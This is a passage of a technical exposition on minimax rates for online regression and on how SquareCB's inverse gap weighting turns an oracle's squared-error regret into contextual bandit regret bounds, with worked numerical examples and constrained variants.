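In other words, for every sequence of "above" and "below" that nature can choose, F contains a function that lies on the chosen side of the witness at each level, by a margin of ε/2. The dimension $\mathrm{fat}_\varepsilon$ is the depth of the deepest shattered tree. In the table, the witness is 1/2 at both levels and the scale is 1. Thresholds shatter bisecting trees of any depth, so their dimension is infinite. Spikes have dimension 1, because a value of 1 at the root determines the function's values at all other inputs.

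Rakhlin and Sridharan bound the size of the smallest cover by $(2eT/\varepsilon)^{\mathrm{fat}_\varepsilon}$, so the entropy is at most the dimension times $\log(2eT/\varepsilon)$. Conversely, covering a shattered tree of depth $n$ closely at every node takes at least $2^n$ trees, by the rounding argument.

### Noise with a quadratic charge

To connect these measures with regret, Rakhlin and Sridharan work out what the regret would be if nature and the forecaster both played perfectly. They start from the last round. By the minimax theorem, the value of the game stays the same if nature first announces the distribution of the outcome y and the forecaster predicts afterwards. The best prediction is then the mean μ, and its excess squared error over a function f is

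$$(\mu - y)^2 - (f(z) - y)^2 \;=\; 2(y-\mu)(f(z)-\mu) - (f(z)-\mu)^2.$$

They repeat the step for the round before, and so on back to the first. The factor y − μ is noise with mean zero, and a symmetrization argument replaces it with random signs. Since later inputs may depend on earlier outcomes, they now depend on earlier signs, which is how the tree enters. For outcomes between −1 and 1, the smallest guaranteed regret is at most

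$$\sup_{z,\,\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_\omega\, \sup_{f\in F}\, \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\,4\,\omega_t\bigl(f(z_t(\omega))-\mu_t(\omega)\bigr) - \bigl(f(z_t(\omega))-\mu_t(\omega)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

(Shifting and rescaling outcomes from [0, 1] changes only the constants.) This is the offset sequential Rademacher complexity, named after the random signs, or Rademacher variables. A lower bound of the same form holds with 1 in place of 4 and a smaller range for μ.

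The first term measures how well some function in F can fit pure noise, and the second, the offset, subtracts each function's squared distance from μ. Suppose F contains only the constants c and −c, and μ is 0. The sum of T random signs has an average size of about $0.8\sqrt{T}$, so the expression is about $3.2\,c\sqrt{T} - c^2T$. With c = 1/2 and a million rounds, the first term is about 1,600 and the offset is 250,000, so the total is far below zero. The total is largest when c is about $1.6/\sqrt{T}$, where it is only about 2.5 for any T. Without the offset, the complexity grows as $\sqrt{T}$ even when F contains only two distinct functions.

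The same cancellation handles any finite set W of trees. In the exponential moment with parameter λ, a node with value a contributes a random-sign factor that averages at most $e^{8\lambda^2a^2}$ and an offset factor of $e^{-\lambda a^2}$. At λ = 1/8 the two cancel, so the exponential moment of each tree is at most 1. These moments sum to at most |W|, so the expected maximum over the set is at most 8 log|W|.

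### The rates and the change at p = 2

For infinite classes, Rakhlin and Sridharan approximate each function by a chain of covers, each twice as fine as the one before. For outcomes between −1 and 1 and any scales ρ < γ ≤ 1, this leads to the bound

$$32\,H(\gamma) \;+\; 12\sqrt{T}\int_\rho^\gamma \sqrt{H(\delta)}\,d\delta \;+\; 4\rho T.$$

Down to scale γ, the offset limits the contribution to the bound from distinguishing functions to a multiple of the entropy. Between γ and ρ, the offset is too weak to help, and the integral adds up the ordinary fluctuations. Ignoring differences between functions below scale ρ adds a term proportional to ρ per round.

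Suppose H(ε) grows as $\varepsilon^{-p}$. The integrand is then $\delta^{-p/2}$, whose integral down to zero is finite for p below 2 and infinite for p above 2. Below 2, we can let ρ be tiny and balance the first two terms. They are of order $\gamma^{-p}$ and $\sqrt{T}\,\gamma^{1-p/2}$, which are equal at $\gamma = T^{-1/(p+2)}$, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) \;\approx\; T^{p/(2+p)} \quad (p<2).$$

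Above 2, the finest scales dominate the integral. The best choice is $\rho = T^{-1/p}$, with γ a constant, and

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) \;\approx\; T^{1-1/p} \quad (p>2).$$

At this scale the fluctuations add up to about ρT, whereas the offset is about ρ²T, so the curvature of squared error no longer makes a difference. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Online Nonparametric Regression with General Loss Functions*, confirm this by comparing squared error with absolute error, which has no curvature. Here are the orders of growth, with values for a million rounds that ignore constants and logarithms.

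| p | Squared error | T = 1,000,000 | Absolute error | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $T^{1/5}$ | 16 | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
| 1 | $T^{1/3}$ | 100 | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
| 2 | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
| 3 | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| 4 | $T^{3/4}$ | 32,000 | $T^{3/4}$ | 32,000 |

The same bound grows with T as slowly as the exponential weights bound for finite classes and the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth bound for linear functions of d features.

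The lower bounds match the upper bounds up to logarithmic factors, but how general they are depends on p. For p of 2 or more, the lower bound holds for every bounded class whose entropy grows at that rate. Nature follows a random path down a shattered tree, as in the threshold game, and some function in F has a loss about ε lower than the forecaster's in every round. For p below 2, the bound holds for a slightly modified class with the same entropy growth, so a particular class may be easier to predict than its entropy suggests.

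The achievable regret also depends on noise. Rakhlin and Sridharan show that if the best function in F has total squared error L*, the regret for p below 2 can be held to order $\sqrt{L^*\log T} + \log T$. This bound reduces to order $\log T$ when some function fits perfectly.

### A forecaster from the proof

The minimax argument shows that a good forecaster exists without constructing one. To obtain it, Rakhlin and Sridharan write down what the argument would give if it started in the middle of the game. After t rounds, define

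$$R_t \;=\; \sup_{z,\,\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_\omega\,\sup_{f\in F}\Bigl[\,\sum_{s>t}\bigl(4\omega_s(f-\mu_s) - (f-\mu_s)^2\bigr) \;-\; \sum_{s\le t}(f(z_s)-y_s)^2\Bigr],$$

where f in the first sum stands for its value at the input $z_s(\omega)$. At the start, $R_0$ is the full offset complexity. At the end, $R_T$ is minus the squared error of the best function.

They call such a quantity an admissible relaxation if, for every new input, there is a prediction $\hat y_t$ that satisfies

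$$(\hat y_t - y_t)^2 + R_t \;\le\; R_{t-1}$$

whatever the outcome. Adding these inequalities over all rounds cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the forecaster's total error minus that of the best function on one side, and $R_0$ on the other. The regret is therefore at most the offset complexity, and all the rates above apply.

When the left side is convex in the outcome, the worst outcome is 1 or −1. The best prediction makes those two cases equally bad, and solving for it gives

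$$\hat y_t = \tfrac14\bigl(R_t^{+} - R_t^{-}\bigr),$$

clipped to [−1, 1], where $R_t^{+}$ and $R_t^{-}$ are the values of $R_t$ if the coming outcome is 1 or −1. The prediction leans toward the outcome that fits better with functions that have done well so far.

The formula uses only two values of R per round, but each is a maximum over all trees of the remaining depth, and with 20 rounds left such a tree has about a million nodes. The generic forecaster is therefore useful mainly for proving that the rates are achievable. Rakhlin and Sridharan also derive practical methods from it by replacing R with a larger, simpler expression that still satisfies the inequality. For linear classes, this gives the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster.

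### When reacting to the past gives nature no advantage

The sequential entropy is at least the ordinary entropy on a fixed sample, since a fixed sample is a special case of a tree. It is at most the uniform entropy, which counts how many functions are needed to approximate every f to within ε at all inputs at once. Those functions form a cover on any tree. If the ordinary and uniform entropies grow at the same rate, the sequential entropy grows at that rate too.

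This determines how entropy grows for many smooth classes. For functions on $[0,1]^d$ whose slope is at most 1, both entropies grow as $\varepsilon^{-d}$. For functions with $k$ orders of smoothness, the exponent is $d/k$, so smoother functions of more variables can be as easy to predict as rougher functions of fewer variables. Threshold functions have no finite uniform cover at small scales, because any two distinct ones differ by 1 at some point.

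For linear functions $\langle\theta, z\rangle$ with θ and z of length at most 1, we can compute the sequential fat-shattering dimension directly. Suppose F shatters a tree of depth n at scale ε. Adding the n shattering inequalities along a path and averaging over random paths gives

$$\frac{n\varepsilon}{2} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\omega\,\Bigl\|\sum_{t=1}^{n}\omega_t z_t(\omega)\Bigr\| \;\le\; \sqrt{n}.$$

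The witness drops out because $w_t$ is fixed before the sign $\omega_t$ is drawn. The last step holds because each new sign is independent of everything before it, so the squared lengths add up. Hence n is at most 4/ε². With enough dimensions, n orthogonal inputs in a fixed order reach this limit, so choosing inputs adaptively does not raise it. This is the case p = 2, up to a logarithm, and it agrees with the $\sqrt{T}$ regret of gradient descent. With d features, the entropy is also at most of order d log(1/ε), consistent with the logarithmic regret of Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth.

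Rakhlin and Sridharan note that where the two entropies match, the rates for arbitrary sequences are the same as those for independent data, if neither case assumes realizability. Under realizability, the slow rate above p = 2 can disappear. Suppose a class has uniform entropy $\varepsilon^{-p}$ and the predictor runs exponential weights on a uniform cover. On arbitrary outcomes, replacing the best f by its neighbour in the cover can increase the loss by about ε per round, and balancing this against the entropy gives only $T^{p/(p+1)}$. But if the outcomes have mean $f^\star$, the expected increase is the squared distance between $f^\star$ and its neighbour, at most ε² per round. The predictions' expected total squared distance to $f^\star$ is then at most $T\varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon^{-p}$, which is of order $T^{p/(2+p)}$ for every p when ε is chosen to balance the two terms. For functions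 of three variables with bounded slope, that is about 4,000 over a million rounds, compared with 10,000 at the slow rate.

Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2021), in *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy*, find the same pattern with independent data. When the model is correct, the error per observation in estimating the outcome's full distribution falls as $n^{-2/(2+p)}$ for all p, including p > 2. Foster and Rakhlin use the rate $T^{p/(2+p)}$ only up to p = 2 when contexts are adversarial and the only assumption about the class is a bound on its sequential entropy. They say that the rate for larger p is not fully understood in this setting.

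### Rates without efficient forecasters

Good predictions can be hard to compute even when the entropy is small. Rakhlin and Sridharan consider weighted averages of at most s functions from a list of M. The regret is of order s log(M/s), up to a logarithm in T. With s = 10 and M = 1,000, s log(M/s) is about 46, but there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose the ten functions, and the argument contains no method that avoids going through them all. Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth on all 1,000 functions is fast but does not use the sparsity, and its regret bound over a million rounds is about 14,000. Smooth functions of several variables have a similar problem, because a uniform cover with entropy 1,000 contains $e^{1000}$ functions.

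Neural networks with suitably bounded weights have an ordinary entropy of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, according to results that Foster and Rakhlin cite, but no efficient forecaster with a matching guarantee is known for them in general. Anyone who uses a network trained by gradient descent in a bandit algorithm therefore assumes that the network's oracle regret is small.

The oracle can also use log loss, which needs its own measure of complexity because its slope is unbounded near probability 0. *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* (2025) develops such a measure from sequential covers of the square roots of the predicted probabilities.

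Hazan and Koren proved in 2016 that an oracle for fitting F to any batch of data is not, in general, enough to build an efficient forecaster, even for finite classes. Recent work therefore restricts how nature can choose the data.

### Smoothed adversaries

A smoothed adversary draws each input from a distribution that can depend on the past, but whose density relative to a fixed base distribution is at most 1/σ. With σ = 1 the inputs are independent, and smaller values give the adversary more freedom. In the threshold game, an interval with base probability m receives the next input with probability at most m/σ, so the adversary cannot keep placing inputs in intervals whose base probability shrinks to zero. A bandit learner's inputs also contain its own actions, but if the base distribution picks among the K actions uniformly, this only replaces σ by σ/K.

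Under this restriction, ordinary complexity is enough for learning, and refitting to past data becomes useful again. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, give an efficient method that works without assuming realizability and without knowing σ or the base distribution. In each round, it draws a fresh normal random number $G_s$ for every past round s, adds $G_s f(z_s)$ to the loss of f in round s, and chooses the f in F with the smallest total. Refitting failed with the constants 0 and 1 because a single outcome could flip the fit, and the noise prevents this. For real-valued predictions, the method averages over several such fits.

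If the ordinary fat-shattering dimension is at most $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the regret is of order $d\sqrt{T/\sigma}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the dimension grows as $\varepsilon^{-p}$, the regret is of order $T^{(2p+1)/(2p+2)}/\sqrt{\sigma}$. With $p = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, this is about 32,000 over a million rounds, whereas the generic forecaster achieves about 100 on a class whose sequential entropy has the same exponent. The difference is partly because the method treats squared error like any other convex loss with bounded slope.

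For squared error specifically, *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (Chen and Yu, 2026) still finds regret of order $\sqrt{dT/\sigma}$ when σ is well below 1, where d is the pseudo-dimension, another ordinary measure of complexity. Chen and Yu also prove a lower bound of the same order for linear predictors with two or more features. This does not contradict the logarithmic bound for Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth, which limits the sizes of θ and the inputs. Their algorithm is impractical because it runs exponential weights over every way of prescribing predictions at some set of rounds, which already means about $10^{32}$ hypotheses for 20 rounds. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (2026) has a bound of the same form for log loss with binary outcomes.

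Chen and Yu show that if realizability holds, plain refitting also achieves a total estimation error of order $\sqrt{dT/\sigma}$, up to logarithms and a factor for the noise. This bound is consistent with the failure of refitting when the contexts of N defectors arrive in order. The past then determines each context, so σ is at most 1/N, and the bound over N rounds is no better than N.

The restriction is hard to justify for prompts. When a user rephrases a question, the next prompt comes from a small set of near-copies, and any fixed base distribution may give that set a probability of one in a billion. Then σ is at most $10^{-9}$, and $\sqrt{T/\sigma}$ over a million rounds is about 32 million, which is more than the largest possible regret.

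## Inverse gap weighting, from predictions to action probabilities

Given accurate predictions, the learner still has to decide which action to play, and always playing the one with the lowest predicted loss is the greedy method, which can get stuck. SquareCB draws its action at random, with probabilities that depend only on the predictions for the current context. In each round it:

1. receives the context and queries the oracle for the predicted loss $\hat y_a$ of each of the K actions,
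2. finds the action b with the lowest predicted loss,
3. gives every other action the probability

$$p_a = \frac{1}{K + \gamma\,(\hat y_a - \hat y_b)},$$

4. gives the remaining probability to b,
5. draws an action from this distribution and observes its loss,
6. updates the oracle with the context, the action and the loss.

Steps 3 and 4 are inverse gap weighting. Because the denominator includes K, each of the other K − 1 actions gets a probability of at most 1/K, so b gets at least 1/K. A larger exploration parameter γ makes these actions' probabilities fall faster as their predicted gaps grow. At γ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and for very large γ the rule is nearly greedy. Here are the probabilities for three answers with predicted losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6.

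| Predicted loss | γ = 10 | γ = 100 | γ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.607 | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.077 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 0.143 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| Cost of exploring, if the predictions are right | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.002 |

The last row multiplies each action's probability by its predicted gap and adds up the results. An action with gap u contributes u/(K + γu), which is less than 1/γ however large the gap is. An answer that looks terrible therefore adds hardly more to the total than one that looks slightly worse than the best, because the rule shows the terrible one much less often.

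Foster and Rakhlin's monograph uses a variant in which every action, including b, gets the probability 1/(λ + 2γ × gap), where λ is the number between 1 and K that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With 2γ = 100, the three answers get 0.886, 0.090 and 0.024. When the predictions are of rewards, an action's gap is the highest prediction minus its own. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026), which studies how to route each query to one of several language models, states SquareCB in this form.

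### The one-round inequality

Fix a round, and let $f_a$ be the true mean loss of action a in the current context. Let $a^\star$ be the truly best action and $p^\star$ the probability that the learner plays it. Foster and Rakhlin prove that inverse gap weighting guarantees

$$\sum_a p_a\,(f_a - f_{a^\star}) \;\le\; \frac{2K}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4}\,D$$

for all predictions and all true losses. The left side is the expected decision regret in this round. On the right, $D = \sum_a p_a\,(\hat y_a - f_a)^2$ is the oracle's expected squared error on the action the learner plays.

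To prove it, write $u_a = \hat y_a - \hat y_b$ for the predicted gap of action a, and $u^\star$ for the predicted gap of $a^\star$. The regret of action a splits into a difference of predicted gaps and two prediction errors:

$$f_a - f_{a^\star} = (u_a - u^\star) + (f_a - \hat y_a) + (\hat y_{a^\star} - f_{a^\star}).$$

Averaging over the learner's action and collecting the two errors that involve $a^\star$ gives

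$$\sum_a p_a u_a \;-\; u^\star \;+\; \sum_{a\neq a^\star} p_a\,(f_a - \hat y_a) \;+\; (1-p^\star)(\hat y_{a^\star} - f_{a^\star}).$$

The sum of the $p_a u_a$ is the expected loss from exploring, calculated from the table. Each of the K − 1 actions other than b contributes less than 1/γ, so the sum is at most (K − 1)/γ.

The prediction errors appear here to the first power, but the oracle's guarantee concerns their squares. Completing the square makes the conversion. For any number z, the square $(\gamma/4)(z - 2/\gamma)^2$ is at least zero, which rearranges to

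$$z \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{4}z^2 + \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

Applying this to every action except $a^\star$ converts their errors to squared errors and leaves a remainder of $(1-p^\star)/\gamma$.

The best action needs more care. Its error affects the regret with weight $1-p^\star$, because the learner loses by not playing it, but it enters the expected squared error with weight only $p^\star$. Completing the square with these weights gives

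$$(1-p^\star)\,z \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{4}\,p^\star z^2 + \frac{(1-p^\star)^2}{\gamma\,p^\star}.$$

The two remainders add up to exactly $(1/p^\star - 1)/\gamma$. This is large when the learner rarely plays the best action, and for an arbitrary rule it could be unbounded. Inverse gap weighting keeps it in check. If $a^\star$ is not b, then $1/p^\star = K + \gamma u^\star$, and the remainder equals

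$$\frac{1/p^\star - 1}{\gamma} = \frac{K-1}{\gamma} + u^\star.$$

The $-u^\star$ in the regret cancels the $u^\star$ here. If $a^\star$ is b, then $u^\star$ is zero and $1/p^\star$ is at most K, so the remainder is at most (K − 1)/γ. Either way, the terms other than the squared error total at most 2(K − 1)/γ, slightly less than the 2K/γ in the inequality.

The rule has this shape because the remainder grows with the inverse probability of the best action, and only the predicted gap can cancel it. The inverse probability can therefore grow no faster than linearly in the gap. Under a softmax rule, which makes probabilities proportional to $e^{-c\hat y_a}$ for some constant c, it grows exponentially. If we choose c so that the answer with predicted loss 0.3 gets about the same probability as under γ = 100, the answer with predicted loss 0.6 appears about once in 20,000 rounds instead of once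 in 43.

That matters if the prediction of 0.6 is wrong. Suppose the third answer's true loss is 0.1, while the other two predictions are exact. With γ = 100, the learner's expected regret is about 0.105 per round. The oracle is off by 0.5 on this answer, which the learner plays with probability 1/43, so the expected squared error is 0.25/43, or about 0.0058. The right side of the inequality is 0.06 + 25 × 0.0058, or about 0.205.

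An oracle whose expected squared errors total at most 28 could keep making this mistake for about 4,800 rounds. With γ = 1,000, the learner tries the third answer less often, so the mistake could last about 45,000 rounds. Under the greedy rule, the squared error would be zero in every round, so the mistake could last forever.

### From one round to the regret bound

Adding the inequality over all T rounds bounds the total expected regret by

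$$\frac{2KT}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4}\sum_{t=1}^T D_t,$$

where $D_t$ is the value of D in round t. The oracle guarantee bounds the sum of the $D_t$ by $2\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) + 16\log(2/\delta)$ with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The losses that actually occur can also differ from their expected values. By the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, this adds at most $\sqrt{2T\log(2/\delta)}$ to the regret, again with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Together,

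$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{CB}}(T) \;\le\; \frac{2KT}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) + 4\gamma\log(2/\delta) + \sqrt{2T\log(2/\delta)}.$$

A larger γ reduces the cost of exploration but makes prediction errors more expensive. Foster and Rakhlin balance the two with

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{KT}{\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) + \log(2/\delta)}}.$$

Their Theorem 1 states that, under realizability, SquareCB with this γ satisfies

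$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{CB}}(T) \;\le\; 4\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)} + 8\sqrt{KT\log(2/\delta)}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ.

With K = 10 answers, a million rounds, a class of a million functions and δ = 0.01, the oracle regret is at most 2 log|F|, or about 27.6, and log(2/δ) is about 5.3. The bound is about 66,500 + 58,200, or roughly 125,000, which is 0.125 per round. This average falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so over 100 million rounds it would be 0.0125. Below about 15,600 rounds, the bound exceeds T and is vacuous.

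The constants 4 and 8 are loose. In this example, γ is about 551, and the four terms of the bound before simplification add up to only about 59,000.

Choosing γ requires a value for the oracle regret, which nobody knows for a neural network, but a moderate error has a limited effect. In the example, the four terms total 59,000. A γ ten times too large raises the total to about 200,000, and a γ ten times too small raises it to about 368,000, both still well below a million.

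A weak oracle raises the bound on decision regret more. For linear functions of 20 features, the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth bound of 217 on the oracle regret gives a decision regret of at most about 245,000. The dimension-free bound of 4,000 for gradient descent gives about 858,000, barely better than the trivial bound of one per round. With gradient descent, the decision regret bound grows as $T^{3/4}$, so it becomes useful only over much longer runs.

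### What the proof leaves out

The bound depends on the class F only through the oracle's regret. The one-round inequality holds for any K predictions and any K true losses, so its proof assumes nothing about the structure of F or how the rounds are related. Foster and Rakhlin point out that the inequality would hold even if nature chose new true losses in every round after seeing the predictions. Realizability matters only for the oracle, which has to predict the true losses well, and only the oracle generalizes across contexts.

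This is why the defectors that mislead an optimistic learner do little harm to SquareCB. With a million contexts that each appear once, exponential weights gives each defector only about a millionth of the weight when its context comes up. The predictions are therefore nearly exact, with a gap of about 1/2 between the good action and the bad one. With the γ of Theorem 1, which is about 246 here, SquareCB plays the bad action with probability about 1/125. Its expected regret is about 4,000, all from exploration that turns out to be unnecessary, compared with 500,000 for optimism.

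The proof requires the probabilities to come from the same predictions whose error the oracle guarantee covers. It also relies on the learner drawing its action at random. If the learner replaced every draw of an unpromising answer with b, say to spare the user, the oracle would never receive the data that could correct its prediction for that answer.

### The game behind the rule

We can read the inequality as a statement about a game that lasts one round. Nature announces the predictions, the learner responds with a distribution p, and nature then chooses the true losses and the action to compare with. The learner pays its expected regret minus γ/4 times the expected squared error. With perfect play on both sides it pays

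$$\mathrm{Val}(\gamma) = \max_{\hat y}\,\min_{p}\,\max_{f,\,a^\star}\; \sum_a p_a\Bigl[f_a - f_{a^\star} - \frac{\gamma}{4}(\hat y_a - f_a)^2\Bigr].$$

Inverse gap weighting shows that this value is at most 2K/γ. (The decision-estimation coefficient extends the same game to other action sets.)

Foster and Rakhlin show that no rule can bring the value down to zero, using an example where the predicted loss is 0 for every action. Whatever distribution the learner chooses, some action has probability at most 1/K. If that action's true loss is 0 and every other action's true loss is 2/γ, which requires γ to be at least 2, then playing any of the others gives regret 2/γ. The squared-error term subtracts (γ/4)(2/γ)² = 1/γ from this, leaving 1/γ. The learner plays one of the others with probability at least 1 − 1/K, so the value is at least (1 − 1/K)/γ.

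This lower bound lacks the factor K, but a small change to the construction supplies it. Nature predicts 1/2 for every action and then lowers the true loss of the least-played action by 2(K − 1)/γ. The learner rarely plays this action, so it almost always misses the better choice, and the expected squared error is small because the prediction is wrong only there. If γ is at least 4(K − 1), the learner's regret minus γ/4 times the expected squared error is at least (K − 1)²/(Kγ). For ten actions this is 8.1/γ, while the proof above gives an upper bound of 18/γ, so inverse gap weighting is within a factor of about 2.2 of the best possible rule in this game.

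The factor $\sqrt{K}$ in Theorem 1 is also unavoidable for a method that must work with every oracle. Consider a bandit without contexts and a class of K functions, each with a different action that is slightly better than the rest. The oracle regret can be as low as order log K, yet Foster and Rakhlin note that the best achievable decision regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. The dependence on K can be weaker for particular classes, such as linear functions, for which the confidence-bound algorithm LinUCB has regret that grows only with a power of log K. However, its guarantee doesn't cover contexts that depend on the learner's past actions.

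### Running cost

Computing the probabilities takes one pass to find the lowest prediction and K − 1 divisions. With a neural network, nearly all the computation in a round is therefore spent on the K predictions and the one update. The predictions can run in parallel.

Finding b requires a prediction for each of the K actions, so these predictions become the bottleneck when K is large. Computing them is practical for ten candidate answers, but not when every possible answer to a prompt is a separate action.

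### Why exploring at a fixed rate costs more

The ε-greedy method can use the same oracle, with b as its greedy action. Its uniform draws add at most ε to the expected regret per round and give every action probability at least ε/K.

The argument in Foster and Rakhlin's monograph shows what this achieves. Since b has the lowest predicted loss, it can be worse than $a^\star$ only if the predictions for the two actions are wrong, so its regret is at most the sum of their absolute errors. Both actions have probability at least ε/K, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds this sum by $\sqrt{2K D_t/\varepsilon}$. Over all rounds, the expected regret is at most

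$$\varepsilon T + \sqrt{\frac{2KT}{\varepsilon}\sum_{t} D_t}.$$

The best ε balances the two terms and gives a bound of order $K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\,(\sum_t D_t)^{1/3}$. In the example with ten answers and a million functions, the squared errors total at most about 140. The best ε is then about 0.09, and the bound is about 266,000. With the same total error and the best γ, inverse gap weighting has a bound of about 53,000.

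A rough calculation with two actions shows that the weakness is in the method as well as the proof. If one action is clearly worse, exploring at a fixed rate ε adds regret on the order of εT. If the losses differ by a small amount Δ and the learner currently favours the wrong action, it gets information about the better one only from its uniform draws. It needs about 1/Δ² of these draws, which takes about 1/(εΔ²) rounds, with regret of about Δ in each. When Δ is $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$, this lasts for the whole run and the total regret is about $\sqrt{T/\varepsilon}$. Lowering ε reduces the regret in the first case but increases it in the second. The best compromise is $\varepsilon = T^{-1/3}$, which gives regret of about $T^{2/3}$ in both cases.

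Inverse gap weighting sets each action's probability according to its predicted gap. With γ of order $\sqrt{T}$, it plays an action with probability of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ if the action is predicted to be clearly worse than the best one, and with probability at least 1/(2K) if the predicted gap is below K/γ.

### Reusing the rule under a cost constraint

The one-round inequality holds for any scores, including scores that combine several predictions. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2026) uses this to add a constraint. Each action has a random cost as well as a reward, both between −1 and 1, and the learner must keep its total cost low. For the assistant, the cost could be how far an answer exceeds a target length, with negative values for shorter answers.

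One oracle predicts rewards and another predicts costs. The learner keeps a running total Q of the costs so far and scores each action by

$$\text{predicted reward} \;-\; \Phi'(Q)\times\text{predicted cost},$$

where Φ is a convex function and Φ′ is its slope. The slope acts as a price on cost, and it rises as the total grows. The learner then applies inverse gap weighting to these scores as if they were ordinary predicted rewards.

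A large weight on the predicted costs magnifies their errors, so the learner lowers γ when this weight is high compared with earlier rounds. Theorem 1 assumes a constant γ, so Sarkar and Sinha instead apply the one-round inequality to the combined score in every round and add up the results. This gives a bound on the reward regret plus Φ(Q), from which they derive all their guarantees by choosing different functions Φ.

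The guarantees depend on which policy the learner is compared with. Let U be the bound on each oracle's total squared error. If the comparison policy never takes an action with positive cost, regret and total cost are both of order $\sqrt{KTU}$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof for this case clips negative costs to zero, so the cost oracle has to predict the mean of the clipped costs. If the comparison policy only has to keep its expected cost at or below zero in each round, both bounds rise to order $\sqrt{K}\,T^{3/4}U^{1/4}$. With K = 10, U = 28 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, each bound is about 230,000 instead of 17,000. Both results allow adversarial contexts.

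When costs can be negative, they can cancel out violations in the total. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) describes a learner whose expected cost alternates between slightly above and slightly below its budget. If the difference is 0.1 each way, the signed total never exceeds 0.1, but over a million rounds the excesses alone add up to 50,000. This matters if the budget limits harmful answers, because harmless answers on one day would not make up for harmful ones on the next.

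Their method chooses the price from the current predictions instead of from past costs. In each round, it finds the smallest price at which the inverse-gap-weighted distribution has a predicted cost within the budget. As the price rises, the best-scoring action can change abruptly, and the predicted cost can jump past the budget. When that happens, the method mixes the distributions from just before and just after the jump. The one-round inequality still holds if scores fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because its proof doesn't assume that range. It also holds for the mixture, because both sides are linear in the action probabilities.

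The sum of the excesses alone is then of order $\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$. The regret bound is larger by a factor of 1/m, where m is the margin by which some policy can stay under the budget, and the learner must know m to set the highest price it may use. The main version also assumes the learner knows the distribution of contexts, but a variant that enforces the budget in every context drops this assumption and allows adversarial contexts. Pandit and colleagues tested the method by using it to choose controllers for a simulated quadrotor and a simulated building. Its violations were 6 to 9 times lower than those of methods that set the price from past costs, and its regret was lower or comparable.

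*Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends the rule to a learner that picks several actions at once and observes the outcome of each, such as an assistant that shows three of ten candidate answers and gets a rating for all three. When the learner picks only one action, the regret bound reduces to SquareCB's $\sqrt{KT\log|F|}$.

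## What the oracle's error does and does not say about decision regret

Theorem 1 turns any bound on the oracle's regret into a bound on SquareCB's decision regret, of order $\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$. The last column of the table shows this bound for ten actions and a million rounds, ignoring constants.

| Class F | Oracle regret | Decision regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| N functions | $\log N$ | $\sqrt{KT\log N}$ | 12,000 (N = 1,000,000) |
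| Linear, d features | $d\log T$ | $\sqrt{dKT\log T}$ | 53,000 (d = 20) |
| Linear, any number of features | $\sqrt{T}$ | $K^{1/2}\,T^{3/4}$ | 100,000 |
| Sequential entropy $\varepsilon^{-p}$, p ≤ 2 | $T^{p/(2+p)}$ | $K^{1/2}\,T^{(1+p)/(2+p)}$ | 32,000 (p = 1) |
| Sequential entropy $\varepsilon^{-p}$, p > 2 | $T^{1-1/p}$ | $K^{1/2}\,T^{1-1/(2p)}$ | 562,000 (p = 4) |

The decision bound grows with the square root of the oracle's regret, so quadrupling that regret only doubles the bound. Even if the oracle's regret doesn't grow with $T$, the bound is still of order $\sqrt{T}$ because the learner has to explore.

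The last row puts the regression rate of Rakhlin and Sridharan into Theorem 1. Foster and Rakhlin state a decision rate for adversarial contexts only up to p = 2, where both formulas give the exponent 3/4. At p = 4 the formula for small p would give 5/6, but the last row gives 7/8. For ten actions and a million rounds, these exponents give regret of 316,000 and 562,000, and the difference grows with the number of rounds. With K and all constants set to 1, the average regret per round falls to 0.1 after a million rounds at the exponent 5/6, but only after 100 million at 7/8.

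The larger exponent may not be necessary. For functions of four variables with bounded slope, where p = 4, the faster estimation rate under realizability lowers the decision exponent to 5/6. The exponent stays at 7/8 when we know only a bound on the class's sequential entropy.

### When these rates are optimal

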